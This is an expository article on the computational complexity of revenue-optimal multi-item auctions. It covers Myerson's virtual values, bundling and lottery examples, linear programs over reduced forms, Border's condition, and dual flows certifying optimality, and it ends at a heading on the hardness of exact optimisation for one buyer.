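# Computing revenue-optimal multi-item auctions when the bidders' value distributions are known

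## What exactly is the question, and what does it mean to be given the distributions?

Optimal auction design is a branch of mechanism design, the study in economics and computer science of how to set the rules of a transaction when participants have private information. Each potential buyer knows what the goods are worth to her, but the seller knows only the probability of each possible value. The seller announces rules that determine who gets what and who pays what, the buyers respond, and the seller wants the rules that bring in the most money on average. The economist Roger Myerson solved this problem for a single good in 1981. Nobody has found a comparable solution for two or more goods, so instead of seeking a formula, many computer scientists have studied whether a computer given the probabilities can find the best rules, or nearly the best ones, in a reasonable time. The answer depends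 heavily on the form in which the computer receives the probabilities and how close to the best revenue it must come.

### Bidders, reports and truthfulness

The seller has m different items, one copy of each, and faces n bidders. Bidder i has a value vᵢⱼ between 0 and H for item j, and her type is the list of her m values. She knows her type, and the seller knows the prior, which is the probability distribution of the bidders' values. In the standard version of the problem, all n × m values are independent, so learning one doesn't help predict any other.

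Bidders differ in how they value sets of items. An additive bidder values a set at the sum of her values for the items in it. A unit-demand bidder values a set at her value for the best single item in it, like a traveller who needs one hotel room. A constant-demand bidder wants at most a fixed number of items, say three. Each bidder wants to maximize her value minus her payment, on average if the outcome is random.

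In a mechanism, or auction, each bidder reports a type, and the rules then fix the probability that each bidder gets each item and the amount each bidder pays. For any one item, the probabilities add up to at most 1. Any equilibrium outcome of a more elaborate auction, such as one with several rounds, can also be reached this way. The seller asks bidders for their types and plays their equilibrium strategies on their behalf, so no bidder has a reason to lie. This is the revelation principle, which Hart and Nisan (2012), in *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items*, trace back to Myerson's paper.

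The remaining conditions say how firmly truth-telling has to pay. Gonczarowski and Weinberg (2018), in *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization*, define them as follows. Let uᵢ be bidder i's value minus payment, averaged over any coin flips in the auction. An auction is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC) if truth-telling is best for each bidder whatever the others report:

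uᵢ(truth, others' reports) ≥ uᵢ(lie, others' reports), for every lie and every combination of the others' reports.

It is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) if the same inequality holds on average over the other bidders' truthful reports. Under ε-BIC, a bidder can gain at most ε by lying, on average over those reports. Because the average depends on the prior, an auction that is BIC for one prior may not be BIC for another. An auction is individually rational (IR) if a truthful bidder never expects to lose by taking part. Gonczarowski and Weinberg require this for every combination of reports, so a truthful bidder can lose money only through the auction's own randomization.

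The optimal revenue is the highest expected sum of payments that any mechanism, including a randomised one, can reach under the stated truthfulness and IR conditions. Every DSIC auction is BIC and every BIC auction is ε-BIC, so weakening the condition never lowers the optimum. With one bidder, DSIC and BIC are the same condition because there are no other reports to average over. With one item, the optimal revenue is the same under both. With several bidders and several items, requiring DSIC instead of BIC can reduce the seller's revenue, as Liu, Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*. For additive bidders, relaxing BIC to ε-BIC raises the optimum by at most 2n√(mHε), a bound that Gonczarowski and Weinberg adapt from earlier work. With n = 2 bidders, m = 20 items, values up to H = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound is less than 0.02.

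When there is only one buyer, a truthful mechanism is equivalent to a list of offers. Each report she can make leads to a list of m probabilities and a price, so she chooses an offer by choosing what to report. If truth-telling is best, she always gets the offer she likes most. Conversely, any list of offers gives a truthful mechanism, in which the seller asks for her type and gives her the offer that a buyer of that type prefers. IR adds only that the list must contain the offer of nothing at price 0. Economists call this equivalence the taxation principle, and *Approximation Schemes for a Unit-Demand Buyer with Independent Items via Symmetries* (Kothari, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) uses it to treat a one-buyer mechanism as a menu, a list of (chance of getting each item, price) pairs. With more bidders, each still faces a menu, but it depends on the others' reports, and all the menus have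 to draw on the same stock of items.

### One item: Myerson's solution

For one item and one buyer the best menu has a single entry besides "nothing". The seller posts the price p that maximises p × Pr[value ≥ p], and no lottery or haggling procedure earns more. For several bidders Myerson's solution rests on a corrected version of each bidder's value. Let her possible values be a₁ < a₂ < … < a_K. If the seller lowers her price from aₖ₊₁ to aₖ, the sale now also goes through when her value is exactly aₖ, but the seller gives up the difference aₖ₊₁ − aₖ whenever her value is higher. Divided by the probability of the value aₖ, the net gain is her virtual value at aₖ,

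Φ(aₖ) = aₖ − (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ) × Pr[value > aₖ] / Pr[value = aₖ],

with Φ(a_K) = a_K at the top. The optimal auction gives the item to the bidder whose reported value has the highest virtual value and keeps it if all virtual values are negative. One repair is sometimes necessary. An allocation rule can be truthful only if a higher report never lowers a bidder's chance of winning, and virtual values do not always rise with values; where they dip, Myerson "irons" them, replacing them by an average over the stretch concerned. Mikami (2026), in *Optimality of Separate Selling with Finite-Support Values*, reads the ironed virtual value as an opportunity cost: it measures what the seller forgoes by giving the item to one bidder rather than another. The solution does rely on independent bidders. For correlated ones the best deterministic auction of a single item is NP-hard even to approximate, as Guo,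 Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson’s Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, recall.

As an example used again below, suppose a bidder's value is 1 or 2 with equal chance. Then Φ(1) = 1 − 1 × (½ / ½) = 0 and Φ(2) = 2. With one such bidder, the prices 1 and 2 both earn 1 on average. With two, the seller can charge 2 and will sell unless both values are 1, so the optimal revenue is 2 × ¾ = 1.5.

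### Two items, each worth 1 or 2

Now suppose a single additive buyer faces two items, each independently worth 1 or 2 to her with equal probability. Applying Myerson's solution to each item separately earns 1 per item, or 2 in total. Hart and Nisan observe that the seller can do better by offering only the pair, at price 3. The four types (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2) are equally likely, and all but the first are willing to pay 3, so the expected revenue is 3 × ¾ = 9/4. A formula that Liu and colleagues prove for two-valued items shows that this is optimal among all mechanisms, including lotteries.

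Selling the items together earns more because the seller can predict the sum of the values better than each value, and so can set a price closer to it. Each value is equally likely to be 1 or 2, whereas the sum is 3 half of the time. The effect grows with the number of items. Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues, in *A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for an Additive Buyer*, consider m items whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. Selling them separately at ½ each earns m/4 on average. When m is large, the sum of the values is very likely to be close to m/2, so a price slightly below m/2 for all the items together earns almost m/2, nearly twice as much.

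Bundling is not optimal for every prior. If each of two items is worth 0 or 1 with equal chance, selling them separately earns 1, while selling only the pair earns ¾. If each is worth 0, 1 or 2 with equal chance, selling separately and selling only the pair both earn 4/3, but the best menu, which offers either item at 2 and the pair at 3, earns 13/9.

Sometimes the best menu contains a lottery. *The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design* (Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos, 2013) gives an example in which the first item is worth 1 or 2 and the second 1 or 3, again with equal chances. The optimal menu offers both items for 4 and, for 2.5, a ticket that yields both items with probability ½ and only the first item otherwise. A buyer who values the second item at 3 takes the pair. A buyer of type (2,1) values the ticket at 2 + ½ = 2.5 and takes it. A buyer of type (1,1) buys nothing. Ties go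 in the seller's favor, since a tiny discount can always settle them. The revenue is (4 + 4 + 2.5)/4 = 2.625, while no menu without lotteries earns more than 2.5.

Selling the items separately is exactly optimal for some priors. Mikami characterises a family of such priors for additive bidders, roughly those in which the values ranked just below the highest are either much lower than it or rare compared with it. For general priors there is no explicit description of the best mechanism, even with one buyer, so the problem has become algorithmic.

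### Two ways to write the distributions down

An algorithm needs the prior as input, commonly in one of two forms. A type list gives every possible type of each bidder with its probability. An item-by-item prior gives a finite distribution for each bidder and item, with all of these distributions independent.

Suppose one buyer has two possible values for each of 20 items. The prior can be given item by item, as 40 values and their probabilities, or as a list of types, where a type specifies the buyer's value for every item. The type list has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 lines, each with 20 values and a probability. In general, with m items and K possible values per item, describing a bidder takes K × m entries item by item or Kᵐ lines as a type list. With ten values for each of 20 items, that is 200 entries or 10²⁰ lines.

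Computer scientists measure running time against the length of the input, and call an algorithm polynomial if its time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. An algorithm that takes time proportional to the number of types is therefore fast if the input lists every type, but exponentially slow if the input is a short description of the distributions. Daskalakis and colleagues call a running time polynomial in 2ᵐ clearly inefficient when m short distributions describe the buyer completely. If a buyer's values for different items are correlated in some arbitrary way, though, writing down the prior already takes time proportional to the number of types, as Cai, Oikonomou and Zhao (2022) note in *Computing Simple Mechanisms*, and no algorithm can be expected to do better than that. The hard and interesting case is when the prior has a short description because the items are independent.

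Some papers use other formats. When all nm values come from one common distribution, Liu and colleagues supply only that distribution and the numbers n and m, which is shorter still. Kothari and colleagues assume that the algorithm can draw samples and can query the price that would earn the most on a single item. Both are always possible with an explicit item-by-item list of reasonable length. Hardness proofs are strongest for the explicit list, because a problem that is hard when the algorithm is given every number remains hard when it is given less.

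### What counts as an answer

When the input is short, the mechanism is too large to print as a table. In the example with 20 two-valued items, the table would need a row for each of the 1,048,576 possible reports. With several bidders, it would need a row for each combination of reports, of which there are K to the power nm. The algorithm instead has to return a procedure that computes, in polynomial time, the allocation probabilities and payments for any combination of reports. Liu and colleagues define "constructing" a mechanism this way. For one buyer, Kothari and colleagues ask for a program that takes her values and returns the menu entry she likes best, even if the full menu is too long to write out.

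Daskalakis and colleagues require less of the output because they want their impossibility result to cover as much as possible. They accept any auction format, and the procedure only has to draw a random outcome with the correct probabilities, without stating those probabilities. But they count the bidders' computation as part of the total, because otherwise a seller could solve the problem by announcing rules that leave all the hard work to the bidders.

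Computing the optimal revenue is a separate task from computing the mechanism. Even with a procedure that gives the mechanism's outcome for any report, the exact revenue is an average over exponentially many combinations of reports. Liu and colleagues prove separately that computing the revenue and computing the mechanism are hard.

The question also depends on how close to optimal the mechanism must be. An exact algorithm must reach the optimal revenue. A (1 − ε)-approximation must earn at least a 1 − ε fraction of it. An up-to-ε optimal mechanism may fall short by at most ε, measured in the same units as the values, which run up to H. The most demanding standard for running time is that it be polynomial in both the input length and 1/ε. A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) reaches a (1 − ε)-approximation in polynomial time for every fixed ε, but the exponent may grow as ε shrinks,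 as in m^(1/ε). A quasi-polynomial scheme (QPTAS) also lets the exponent grow slowly with the input length, like a power of its logarithm. For m = 1,000 items, m³ is a billion steps, m^(log₂ m) is about 10³⁰, and 2ᵐ is about 10³⁰¹. Because these categories describe only how running time grows, a PTAS can still be too slow to use. At ε = 0.1, m^(1/ε) is also 10³⁰ for 1,000 items.

Which kind of ε is meant affects what counts as a solution. Revenue can be as large as mH, so guaranteeing an absolute loss of at most δ from a (1 − ε)-approximation may require setting ε = δ/(mH). If the running time is polynomial in 1/ε, it stays polynomial in m, H and 1/δ after this substitution. If it is m^(1/ε), it becomes m^(mH/δ), which is exponential in the number of items. A PTAS on its own would therefore not yield up-to-ε optimal mechanisms in polynomial time. Conversely, Kothari and colleagues note that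 an absolute guarantee can give a relative one if no value exceeds c times the optimal revenue. One can then rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1, and an additive error of ε/c gives a (1 − ε)-approximation.

### The open question

Gonczarowski and Weinberg leave open whether, "given the distributions explicitly", one can find an up-to-ε optimal mechanism in polynomial time for bidders with independent values between 0 and H. The input is a finite distribution for each bidder and each item, together with an ε > 0. The output is a procedure that computes allocations and payments for any reports. The resulting auction must be IR, must be BIC exactly or up to a small error, and must earn at most ε less than the optimal revenue. The meaning of "polynomial time" is not fully specified, but their efficient algorithm for one item runs in time polynomial in n, H and 1/ε, and the natural reading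 for many items adds m and K to that list. They also observe that a positive answer would immediately make their method for learning auctions from samples efficient, which is one reason the question has attracted interest beyond auction theory.

A good part of the surrounding territory is settled. The table shows what is known for each input and each accuracy target.

| Accuracy target | Type list | Item-by-item prior |
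|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | Polynomial time under BIC; #P-hard under DSIC (Liu and colleagues) | #P-hard, already for one additive buyer and two values per item (Daskalakis and colleagues) |
| Within an additive ε, in time polynomial in 1/ε | Polynomial time under BIC | Open (Gonczarowski and Weinberg) |
| (1 − ε)-approximation for every fixed ε | Polynomial time under BIC | QPTAS for one unit-demand buyer (Kothari and colleagues); open for one additive buyer |
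| Some constant fraction of the optimum | Polynomial time | Polynomial time, for additive, unit-demand and more general bidders (Cai and colleagues) |

#P-hard means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, which hardly anyone believes possible in polynomial time. The entry for exact optimisation on item-by-item priors therefore closes the door on exact answers, though it has no direct bearing on approximate ones. Nor does hardness require different items or unusual bidders. Liu and colleagues show that a single additive buyer is enough even when all items share one distribution, provided that the number K of possible values may grow. The result for DSIC in the table is theirs too, and it holds with only two items, where a bidder has just K² types and the type list is short. Under BIC, by contrast, a linear program whose size is polynomial in the total number of types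 finds the optimum. This has a useful consequence for item-by-item priors with a fixed number of items, say two or five: since Kᵐ is then a polynomial in K, one can simply write out the type list and solve that.

The remaining case has many independent items, and a slightly suboptimal answer is acceptable. For one buyer, the strongest positive result is a 2019 quasi-polynomial-time approximation scheme for unit-demand bidders. *Benchmark-Tight Approximation Ratio of Simple Mechanism for a Unit-Demand Buyer* (June 2026) still describes it as the only progress towards the best lottery menu for such a buyer. In *A QPTAS For Up-To-ϵ Revenue Maximization With Multiple Constant-Demand Bidders*, Chakarov, Weinberg and Xue (2025) extend it to several constant-demand bidders, with an ε-BIC mechanism, as long as either the number of bidders or the number of items is constant. For an additive buyer,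 like the one in the example with values 1 and 2, a quasi-polynomial scheme exists if every item has a bounded number of possible values or if all items have the same distribution. For many differently distributed items with no such bound, Kothari and colleagues left open whether any algorithm reaches a (1 − ε)-approximation in less than exponential time.

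## When every possible type is listed, how is the best auction computed?

If the input lists every type of every bidder, the best auction can be found by solving a linear program, which maximises a linear function of its variables under linear constraints. Computers can solve linear programs in time polynomial in their size, which is enough to solve the one-buyer case efficiently. For several bidders the obvious program is exponentially large, but around 2012 computer scientists found a much smaller one with the same solution.

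### The linear program

Take n additive bidders whose types are independent of one another, and let each bidder have T possible types. One bidder's values for different items may depend on each other in any way. Write fᵢ(t) for the probability that bidder i has type t, and tⱼ for the value that type t places on item j. For every combination v of reports, one from each bidder, the unknowns are xᵢⱼ(v), the probability that bidder i gets item j, and pᵢ(v), her payment. The program maximises the expected sum of the payments under these constraints:

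- Truthfulness (BIC): for each bidder i, each type t and each lie t′,
 E[Σⱼ tⱼ xᵢⱼ(t, others) − pᵢ(t, others)] ≥ E[Σⱼ tⱼ xᵢⱼ(t′, others) − pᵢ(t′, others)],
 where the average runs over the other bidders' truthful reports.
- IR: the left-hand side of that inequality is at least 0.
- Supply: for each item j and each combination v, the probabilities xᵢⱼ(v) are non-negative and add up to at most 1 over the bidders.

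All of this is linear because the unknowns are multiplied only by known values and probabilities. Lotteries allow each xᵢⱼ(v) to be any number between 0 and 1. Without them, each would have to be exactly 0 or 1, and the program would no longer be linear.

For the single buyer who values each of two items at 1 or 2, there are four types, so the program has eight probabilities and four prices. It has twelve truthfulness constraints, four IR constraints and eight upper limits of 1 on the probabilities. A computer solves it almost instantly and finds a maximum revenue of 9/4, which the seller earns by offering the two items together at price 3.

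The number of report combinations grows exponentially with the number of bidders. In *A Constructive Approach to Reduced-Form Auctions with Applications to Multi-Item Mechanism Design*, Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2011) count (m + 1) × n × Tⁿ unknowns in the program for n bidders with T types each and m items. With ten bidders, 20 types each and three items, the input has 200 lines, but the program has about 4 × 10¹⁴ unknowns.

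### Reduced forms

Under BIC, a bidder who is choosing what to report does not need to know what happens in each combination of reports. She needs only averages. Let πᵢⱼ(t′) be the probability that bidder i wins item j when she reports t′ and the others report truthfully, and let qᵢ(t′) be her average payment. If her true type is t, reporting t′ gives her on average

Σⱼ tⱼ πᵢⱼ(t′) − qᵢ(t′).

The table of all the πᵢⱼ(t′) is the auction's reduced form. Truthfulness, IR and revenue depend only on π and q, so one can rewrite the program with these as the unknowns. In the example with ten bidders, the rewritten program has 800 unknowns, about 4,000 truthfulness constraints and 200 IR constraints.

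The rewriting assumes that bidders are independent and that their values are additive. Under independence, a bidder's own type tells her nothing about the others' reports, so one table serves all her types. For correlated bidders, *Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2012) uses a larger table with an entry for every pair of reported type and true type. Under additivity, a bidder's expected value for the outcome depends only on her chance of winning each item. This is not true of a unit-demand buyer. Suppose she values each of two items at 1. Giving her one item chosen at random is worth 1 to her, while giving her both items with probability ½ and nothing otherwise is worth ½. She gets each item with probability ½ in both cases, so both have the same reduced form.

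The supply constraints are harder to carry over because they limit the allocation for each combination of reports, and the reduced form doesn't record those combinations. The reduced form lists each type's chances of winning, so the program needs a way to determine which lists a seller can achieve.

### Border's condition

Consider one item and two bidders, each of whom independently values it at 1 (a low type) or 2 (a high type) with equal chance. Suppose the seller promises a high type a ¾ chance of winning and a low type a ¼ chance. She can keep both promises by giving the item to the bidder with the higher value and tossing a coin when the values are equal. A high type then always beats a low type and beats another high type half the time, so its chance of winning is ½ + ¼ = ¾. A low type can win only against another low type, and does so half the time, so its chance is ½ × ½ = ¼.

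Now suppose the seller promises a high type a 0.9 chance of winning and a low type no chance. No auction can keep these promises, even though she would give away only 2 × ½ × 0.9 = 0.9 of an item on average and has one to sell. A high type would have to win in 0.9 of all auctions, but at least one high type is present in only ¾ of them.

The same test applies to any group S of bidder–type pairs. The item can go to a member of S only if at least one member is present, so

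The sum of fᵢ(t) πᵢ(t) over the pairs (i, t) in S is at most 1 − Πᵢ (1 − Pr[bidder i's type is in S]).

Every feasible reduced form must pass this test for every group. The economist Kim Border proved in 1991 that, when the bidders are alike, any reduced form that passes all the tests is feasible. Later work extended the theorem to bidders with different distributions. In the example, the tests require that the high and low types' chances are each at most ¾ and add up to at most 1.

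There are far too many groups to test one by one. It is enough to consider groups that contain, for each bidder, all the types whose promised chance reaches some threshold. When the bidders are alike, a common threshold suffices and at most T conditions remain. When they differ, each bidder can have her own threshold, and there are about Tⁿ conditions, again around 10¹³ for ten bidders with 20 types each. Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg's 2011 paper reduces this to nT conditions, 200 in the example, by finding the right way to compare promises made to different bidders. One of their examples has two bidders with a high and a low type each:

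| Bidder and type | Probability of the type | Promised chance | Shaded chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 2, high | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bidder 1, high | 1/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Bidder 2, low | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| Bidder 1, low | 7/8 | 0 | 0 |

The shaded chance is the promised chance multiplied by the probability that the same bidder has a type with an equal or smaller promised chance. The test sorts the pairs by shaded chance and checks Border's condition for the top pair, the top two, and so on. The top two pairs fail because their promised chances require one of them to win with probability ½ × 1 + ⅛ × ⅝ = 37/64, but at least one of them is present with probability only 1 − ½ × ⅞ = 36/64. Sorting by promised chance instead would put bidder 2's low type second, and every check would pass even though the promises cannot all be kept.

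Shading works because it puts different bidders on a common scale. Suppose an auction ranks all the bidder–type pairs and gives the item to the highest-ranked pair present. A type's promised chance of winning is then the probability that it outranks the types of all the other bidders. Shading multiplies this by the probability that the type also ranks at least as high as a fresh draw from its own bidder's distribution. The product is the probability of outranking a full set of n random types, one per bidder, which is the same comparison for every bidder. Sorting and checking take time of order nT log(nT).

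### Separation oracles and the ellipsoid method

The ellipsoid method solves linear programs without reading the full list of constraints. It needs a separation oracle, a procedure that takes a proposed solution and either confirms that it meets every constraint or returns a constraint that it violates. The sorted check above is such an oracle for Border's conditions.

The method works in a space with one dimension per unknown. It keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that must contain the best solution, and in each round it tests the centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the oracle returns a boundary, and the method discards the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side of it. If the centre violates nothing, the method discards the half with lower revenue. It then encloses the remaining half in a new, smaller ellipsoid and repeats. The volume shrinks by a predictable factor each time,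 so the number of rounds is polynomial in the number of unknowns and the length of the numbers involved. The method can therefore handle Tⁿ constraints as long as the oracle is fast, but not an exponential number of unknowns.

For several items and additive bidders, the oracle can treat each item separately. An additive bidder can take any set of items, so if each item has an allocation rule that keeps the promises for that item, the seller can run all those rules side by side on the same reports. The rule for one item need not depend on who wins the others, but it may still depend on a bidder's whole type. In the example with values 1 and 2, the buyer of type (1,2) gets the first item and the buyer of type (1,1) does not, although both value it at 1.

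### From probabilities back to an auction

The linear program returns a table of probabilities and prices, but the seller still needs rules that produce those probabilities. The feasible reduced forms for one item make up a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and any point in it is a weighted average of at most nT + 1 corners. Each corner corresponds to a rule that ranks all the bidder–type pairs along with the option of keeping the item, and gives the item to the highest-ranked pair present unless keeping it ranks higher. Each type's rank can be turned into a number, called its virtual value for the item, which is positive if the type ranks above keeping the item and negative if it ranks below. For each item, the optimal auction draws one of these rankings at random with the computed weights and gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or to nobody if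 all the virtual values are negative.

The auction obtained in this way can differ from others with the same reduced form. With two bidders and two equally likely types A and B, a seller might give the item to bidder 1 when the types match and to bidder 2 when they differ. The 2012 paper shows that no ranking of types does this, because the required inequalities contradict each other. But every type wins with probability ½, so tossing a coin between the bidders gives the same reduced form, incentives and revenue.

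The program guarantees only that a bidder's average payment is at most her average value, so she could lose money in some outcomes. The seller can prevent this by adjusting the prices. Suppose a bidder expects items worth 4 to her and should pay 3 on average. The seller charges her 75% of her reported value for whatever she receives. Her average payment is still 3, and she never pays more than her items are worth to her.

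Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg prove that this procedure finds an exactly optimal BIC auction for additive bidders in time polynomial in n, m and T, even if each bidder's values for different items are arbitrarily correlated. Alaei, Fu and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Auctions via Multi- to Single-agent Reduction*, independently found another way to compress the program. They solve a one-bidder problem for each bidder, given her chances of being served, and then combine the solutions. Their description of the feasible reduced forms adds roughly (nT)² unknowns and as many inequalities, all of which can be written down in full.

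### From revenue to welfare

Checking each item separately fails when there are limits on which items a bidder can receive together. For unit-demand bidders, the seller can restore the reduced form by considering only auctions that give each bidder at most one item. She can turn any auction into one of these by giving each bidder only the item that is best according to the bidder's report. A truthful bidder loses nothing, and lying becomes no more attractive. But the promises must now hold jointly for all items, since no bidder may receive two. Parikshit Gopalan, Noam Nisan and Tim Roughgarden proved in 2015 that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient exact separation oracle exists for such promises.

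*Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* gets around this by accepting a small error. The paper reduces finding the best auction to maximising welfare, a problem without incentives where items are assigned to make the bidders' total value as high as possible. When each bidder wants one house, this is the familiar problem of finding the best matching between people and houses. The approach also covers other restrictions, such as appointments with several doctors where nobody may hold two overlapping slots, or public projects that the seller must provide to everyone or to no one.

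Suppose each entry πᵢⱼ(t) of the reduced form has a weight wᵢⱼ(t), positive or negative. The weighted sum Σ wᵢⱼ(t) πᵢⱼ(t) is the expected total of wᵢⱼ(t)/fᵢ(t) over the items that the auction hands out. An auction therefore maximises this sum if it replaces each bidder's reported values with the numbers wᵢⱼ(t)/fᵢ(t) and picks the best allocation for each combination of reports. This is welfare maximisation with virtual values in place of true ones. Every corner of the polytope of feasible reduced forms maximises some weighted sum of this kind, so every feasible reduced form comes from a random choice among at most mnT + 1 such rules.

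The same argument gives the oracle, because a reduced form is infeasible exactly when some choice of weights makes its weighted sum higher than the maximum achievable virtual welfare. The algorithm searches for such weights by solving a second linear program inside the first, calling the welfare algorithm at each step.

The expected virtual welfare is an average over Tⁿ combinations of reports, which is too many to enumerate, so the algorithm averages over a polynomial number of random combinations instead. A type with a tiny probability would probably never appear in this sample, which would then contain no information about the promises made to that type. The algorithm therefore draws extra combinations for every bidder and every type, with that bidder's type fixed. With high probability, the polytope for the sampled combinations is close to the true one.

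If all values lie between 0 and 1, the auction is ε-BIC and earns at most ε less than the optimum, except with a failure probability η that the seller can choose. The running time is polynomial in n, m, T, 1/ε, log(1/η), the length of the numbers in the input and the running time of the welfare algorithm. For values up to H, the error in revenue grows to εH. Like Myerson's auction, this one replaces each report by virtual values and then chooses the best allocation, but it may randomise between several ways of doing so. An algorithm computes the virtual values and prices, whereas Myerson gave a formula for them.

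### Virtual values from a flow between types

The linear program finds the best auction but doesn't show why no other auction earns more. Its dual can be used to show this, since it is a second linear program in which every feasible solution gives an upper bound on the revenue. *A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design* (Cai, Devanur and Weinberg, 2018) interprets the dual solutions as flows between types and derives the virtual values from them.

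Treat staying away as an additional type ∅, which gets nothing and pays nothing. IR then becomes the condition that no type gains by reporting ∅. For one bidder, choose a number λ(t, t′) ≥ 0 for each pair of types, and add to the revenue λ(t, t′) times the amount that type t would lose by reporting t′ instead of the truth. In a truthful auction none of these amounts is negative, so the total is at least as large as the revenue. In this total, the payment q(t) appears multiplied by

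f(t) + Σ λ(t′, t) − Σ λ(t, t′),

where both sums run over t′. If this factor were not zero, some payment would make the total arbitrarily large and the bound useless. Setting it to zero for every type turns λ into a flow. A source sends the amount f(t) to each type t, the amount λ(t, t′) runs from t to t′, everything that enters a type also leaves it, and all of it ends at ∅. The payments then cancel, and the total becomes Σ f(t) Σⱼ πⱼ(t) Φⱼ(t), with

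Φⱼ(t) = tⱼ − (1/f(t)) × Σ λ(t′, t) × (t′ⱼ − tⱼ).

Φⱼ(t), the virtual value of type t for item j, is the type's true value minus a correction for other types that might imitate it. If a type t′ with higher values is tempted to report t, selling to t means the seller must give t′ a larger discount. The flow from t′ to t determines how heavily this effect counts in the correction.

For any flow, the revenue of any BIC auction is at most its expected virtual surplus, which is the expected sum of the virtual values of the items that the bidders receive. This surplus is highest when each item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value for it, provided that value is positive. An auction's revenue equals its expected virtual surplus if flow runs from t to t′ only where type t is indifferent between telling the truth and reporting t′. Cai, Devanur and Weinberg show that, for the best flow,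 the highest expected virtual surplus equals the optimal revenue, and the optimal auction picks an allocation with the highest virtual surplus for every combination of reports.

With one item, the natural flow runs down the list of values one step at a time. All the probability above aₖ passes from aₖ₊₁ to aₖ, so λ = Pr[value > aₖ], and the formula gives Myerson's virtual value. Ironing corresponds to adding the same amount of flow from a low type to a higher one and back. This leaves the balance at each type unchanged, but lowers the virtual value of the low type and raises that of the high type, so adding enough flow removes a dip in the virtual values.

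### The flow that proves 9/4 optimal

For the buyer with two items worth 1 or 2 each, the source sends ¼ to each of the four types. Let type (2,2) pass on its ¼ in equal halves, ⅛ to (1,2) and ⅛ to (2,1). Each of these two types now has ¼ + ⅛ = ⅜ and passes all of it to (1,1), which sends everything to ∅. The formula gives the following virtual values:

| Type | Flow in from other types | Virtual values | Highest virtual surplus |
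|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | none | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| (1,2) | ⅛ from (2,2) | ½ and 2 | 2.5 |
| (2,1) | ⅛ from (2,2) | 2 and ½ | 2.5 |
| (1,1) | ⅜ from (1,2) and ⅜ from (2,1) | −½ and −½ | 0 |

For type (1,2), the first item's virtual value is 1 − 4 × ⅛ × (2 − 1) = ½. For type (1,1), each item's virtual value is 1 − 4 × ⅜ × (2 − 1) = −½. The expected virtual surplus is therefore at most ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 4 = 9/4, and no truthful mechanism, with or without lotteries, earns more. Offering the pair at price 3 earns 9/4, so it is optimal.

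The flow also helps explain why selling the items separately isn't optimal. Myerson's virtual value for a single item worth 1 is 0. For the flow to reproduce it at both (1,2) and (2,1), each of them would have to receive ¼ from (2,2), or ½ in total, but only ¼ enters that type. The seller has to deter a buyer of type (2,2) from imitating either type, but she doesn't have to compensate him separately for each. The revenue bound therefore stays above 2, the revenue from separate sales, and bundling attains it.

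The same flow certifies that the lottery is optimal in the example where the first item is worth 1 or 2 and the second 1 or 3. The virtual values are (2, 3) for type (2,3), (½, 3) for type (1,3), (2, 0) for type (2,1) and (−½, −2) for type (1,1). The highest expected virtual surplus is (5 + 3.5 + 2 + 0)/4 = 2.625, which equals the revenue of the menu with the ticket. Type (2,1) has a virtual value of 0 for the second item, so the bound doesn't depend on her probability of getting it. The prices determine that probability. If the ticket gives the second item with probability z, the seller can charge type (2,1) 2 + z for it. A buyer of type (2,3) would then gain 2z from the ticket, and she gains 1 from buying the pair at 4. Flow runs between these two types, so the gains must be equal, and z is ½.

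Mertzanidis and Terzoglou (2024), in *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms*, use flows to design auctions directly. They guess a flow, give each item to the bidder with the highest non-negative virtual value, set the payments that the flow implies, and check whether the result is truthful and IR. If so, the auction is optimal. When every item has the same two possible values, low and high, with the same probabilities for every bidder, their flow generalises the one above. Each type splits its flow equally among the types obtained by changing one of its high values to low. The flow doesn't change with the number of bidders.

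With two bidders and the values 1 and 2, this gives an auction that awards each item to a bidder who values it at 2, if there is one. If both bidders value the item at 1, it goes to a bidder who values the other item at 2, and the seller keeps it if neither does. For each item, the highest virtual value is 2 with probability ¾ and ½ with probability 3/16, so the seller expects 1.5 + 3/32 per item and 51/16 ≈ 3.19 in total. Running Myerson's auction for each item separately earns an expected 3.

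### Independent items and the number of types

All these running times are polynomial in T, the number of types, which is Kᵐ when a bidder's m values are independent. With two items, ten values per item and ten bidders, each bidder has 100 types, and the reduced program has a manageable 3,000 unknowns and about 100,000 truthfulness constraints. With 20 items, each bidder has 10²⁰ types and the program is too large to solve, so the method is polynomial only for a fixed number of items. Liu and colleagues note that under DSIC even this reduction fails, because averages over the others' reports no longer suffice.

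Reduced forms remove the number of bidders from the exponent but not the number of items. With a single buyer, Border's condition only requires that no probability exceed 1, yet the program still has (m + 1) × Kᵐ unknowns. The ellipsoid method doesn't help, because it can handle exponentially many constraints only when there are few unknowns. The dual doesn't help either, because a flow needs a number for every pair of types, about K²ᵐ in all. Identical items allow a smaller program, since types that differ only in the order of their values can share unknowns, but when every item has its own distribution, each of the Kᵐ types may need its own entry in the menu.

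## Why is the exact optimum hard to compute even for one buyer?

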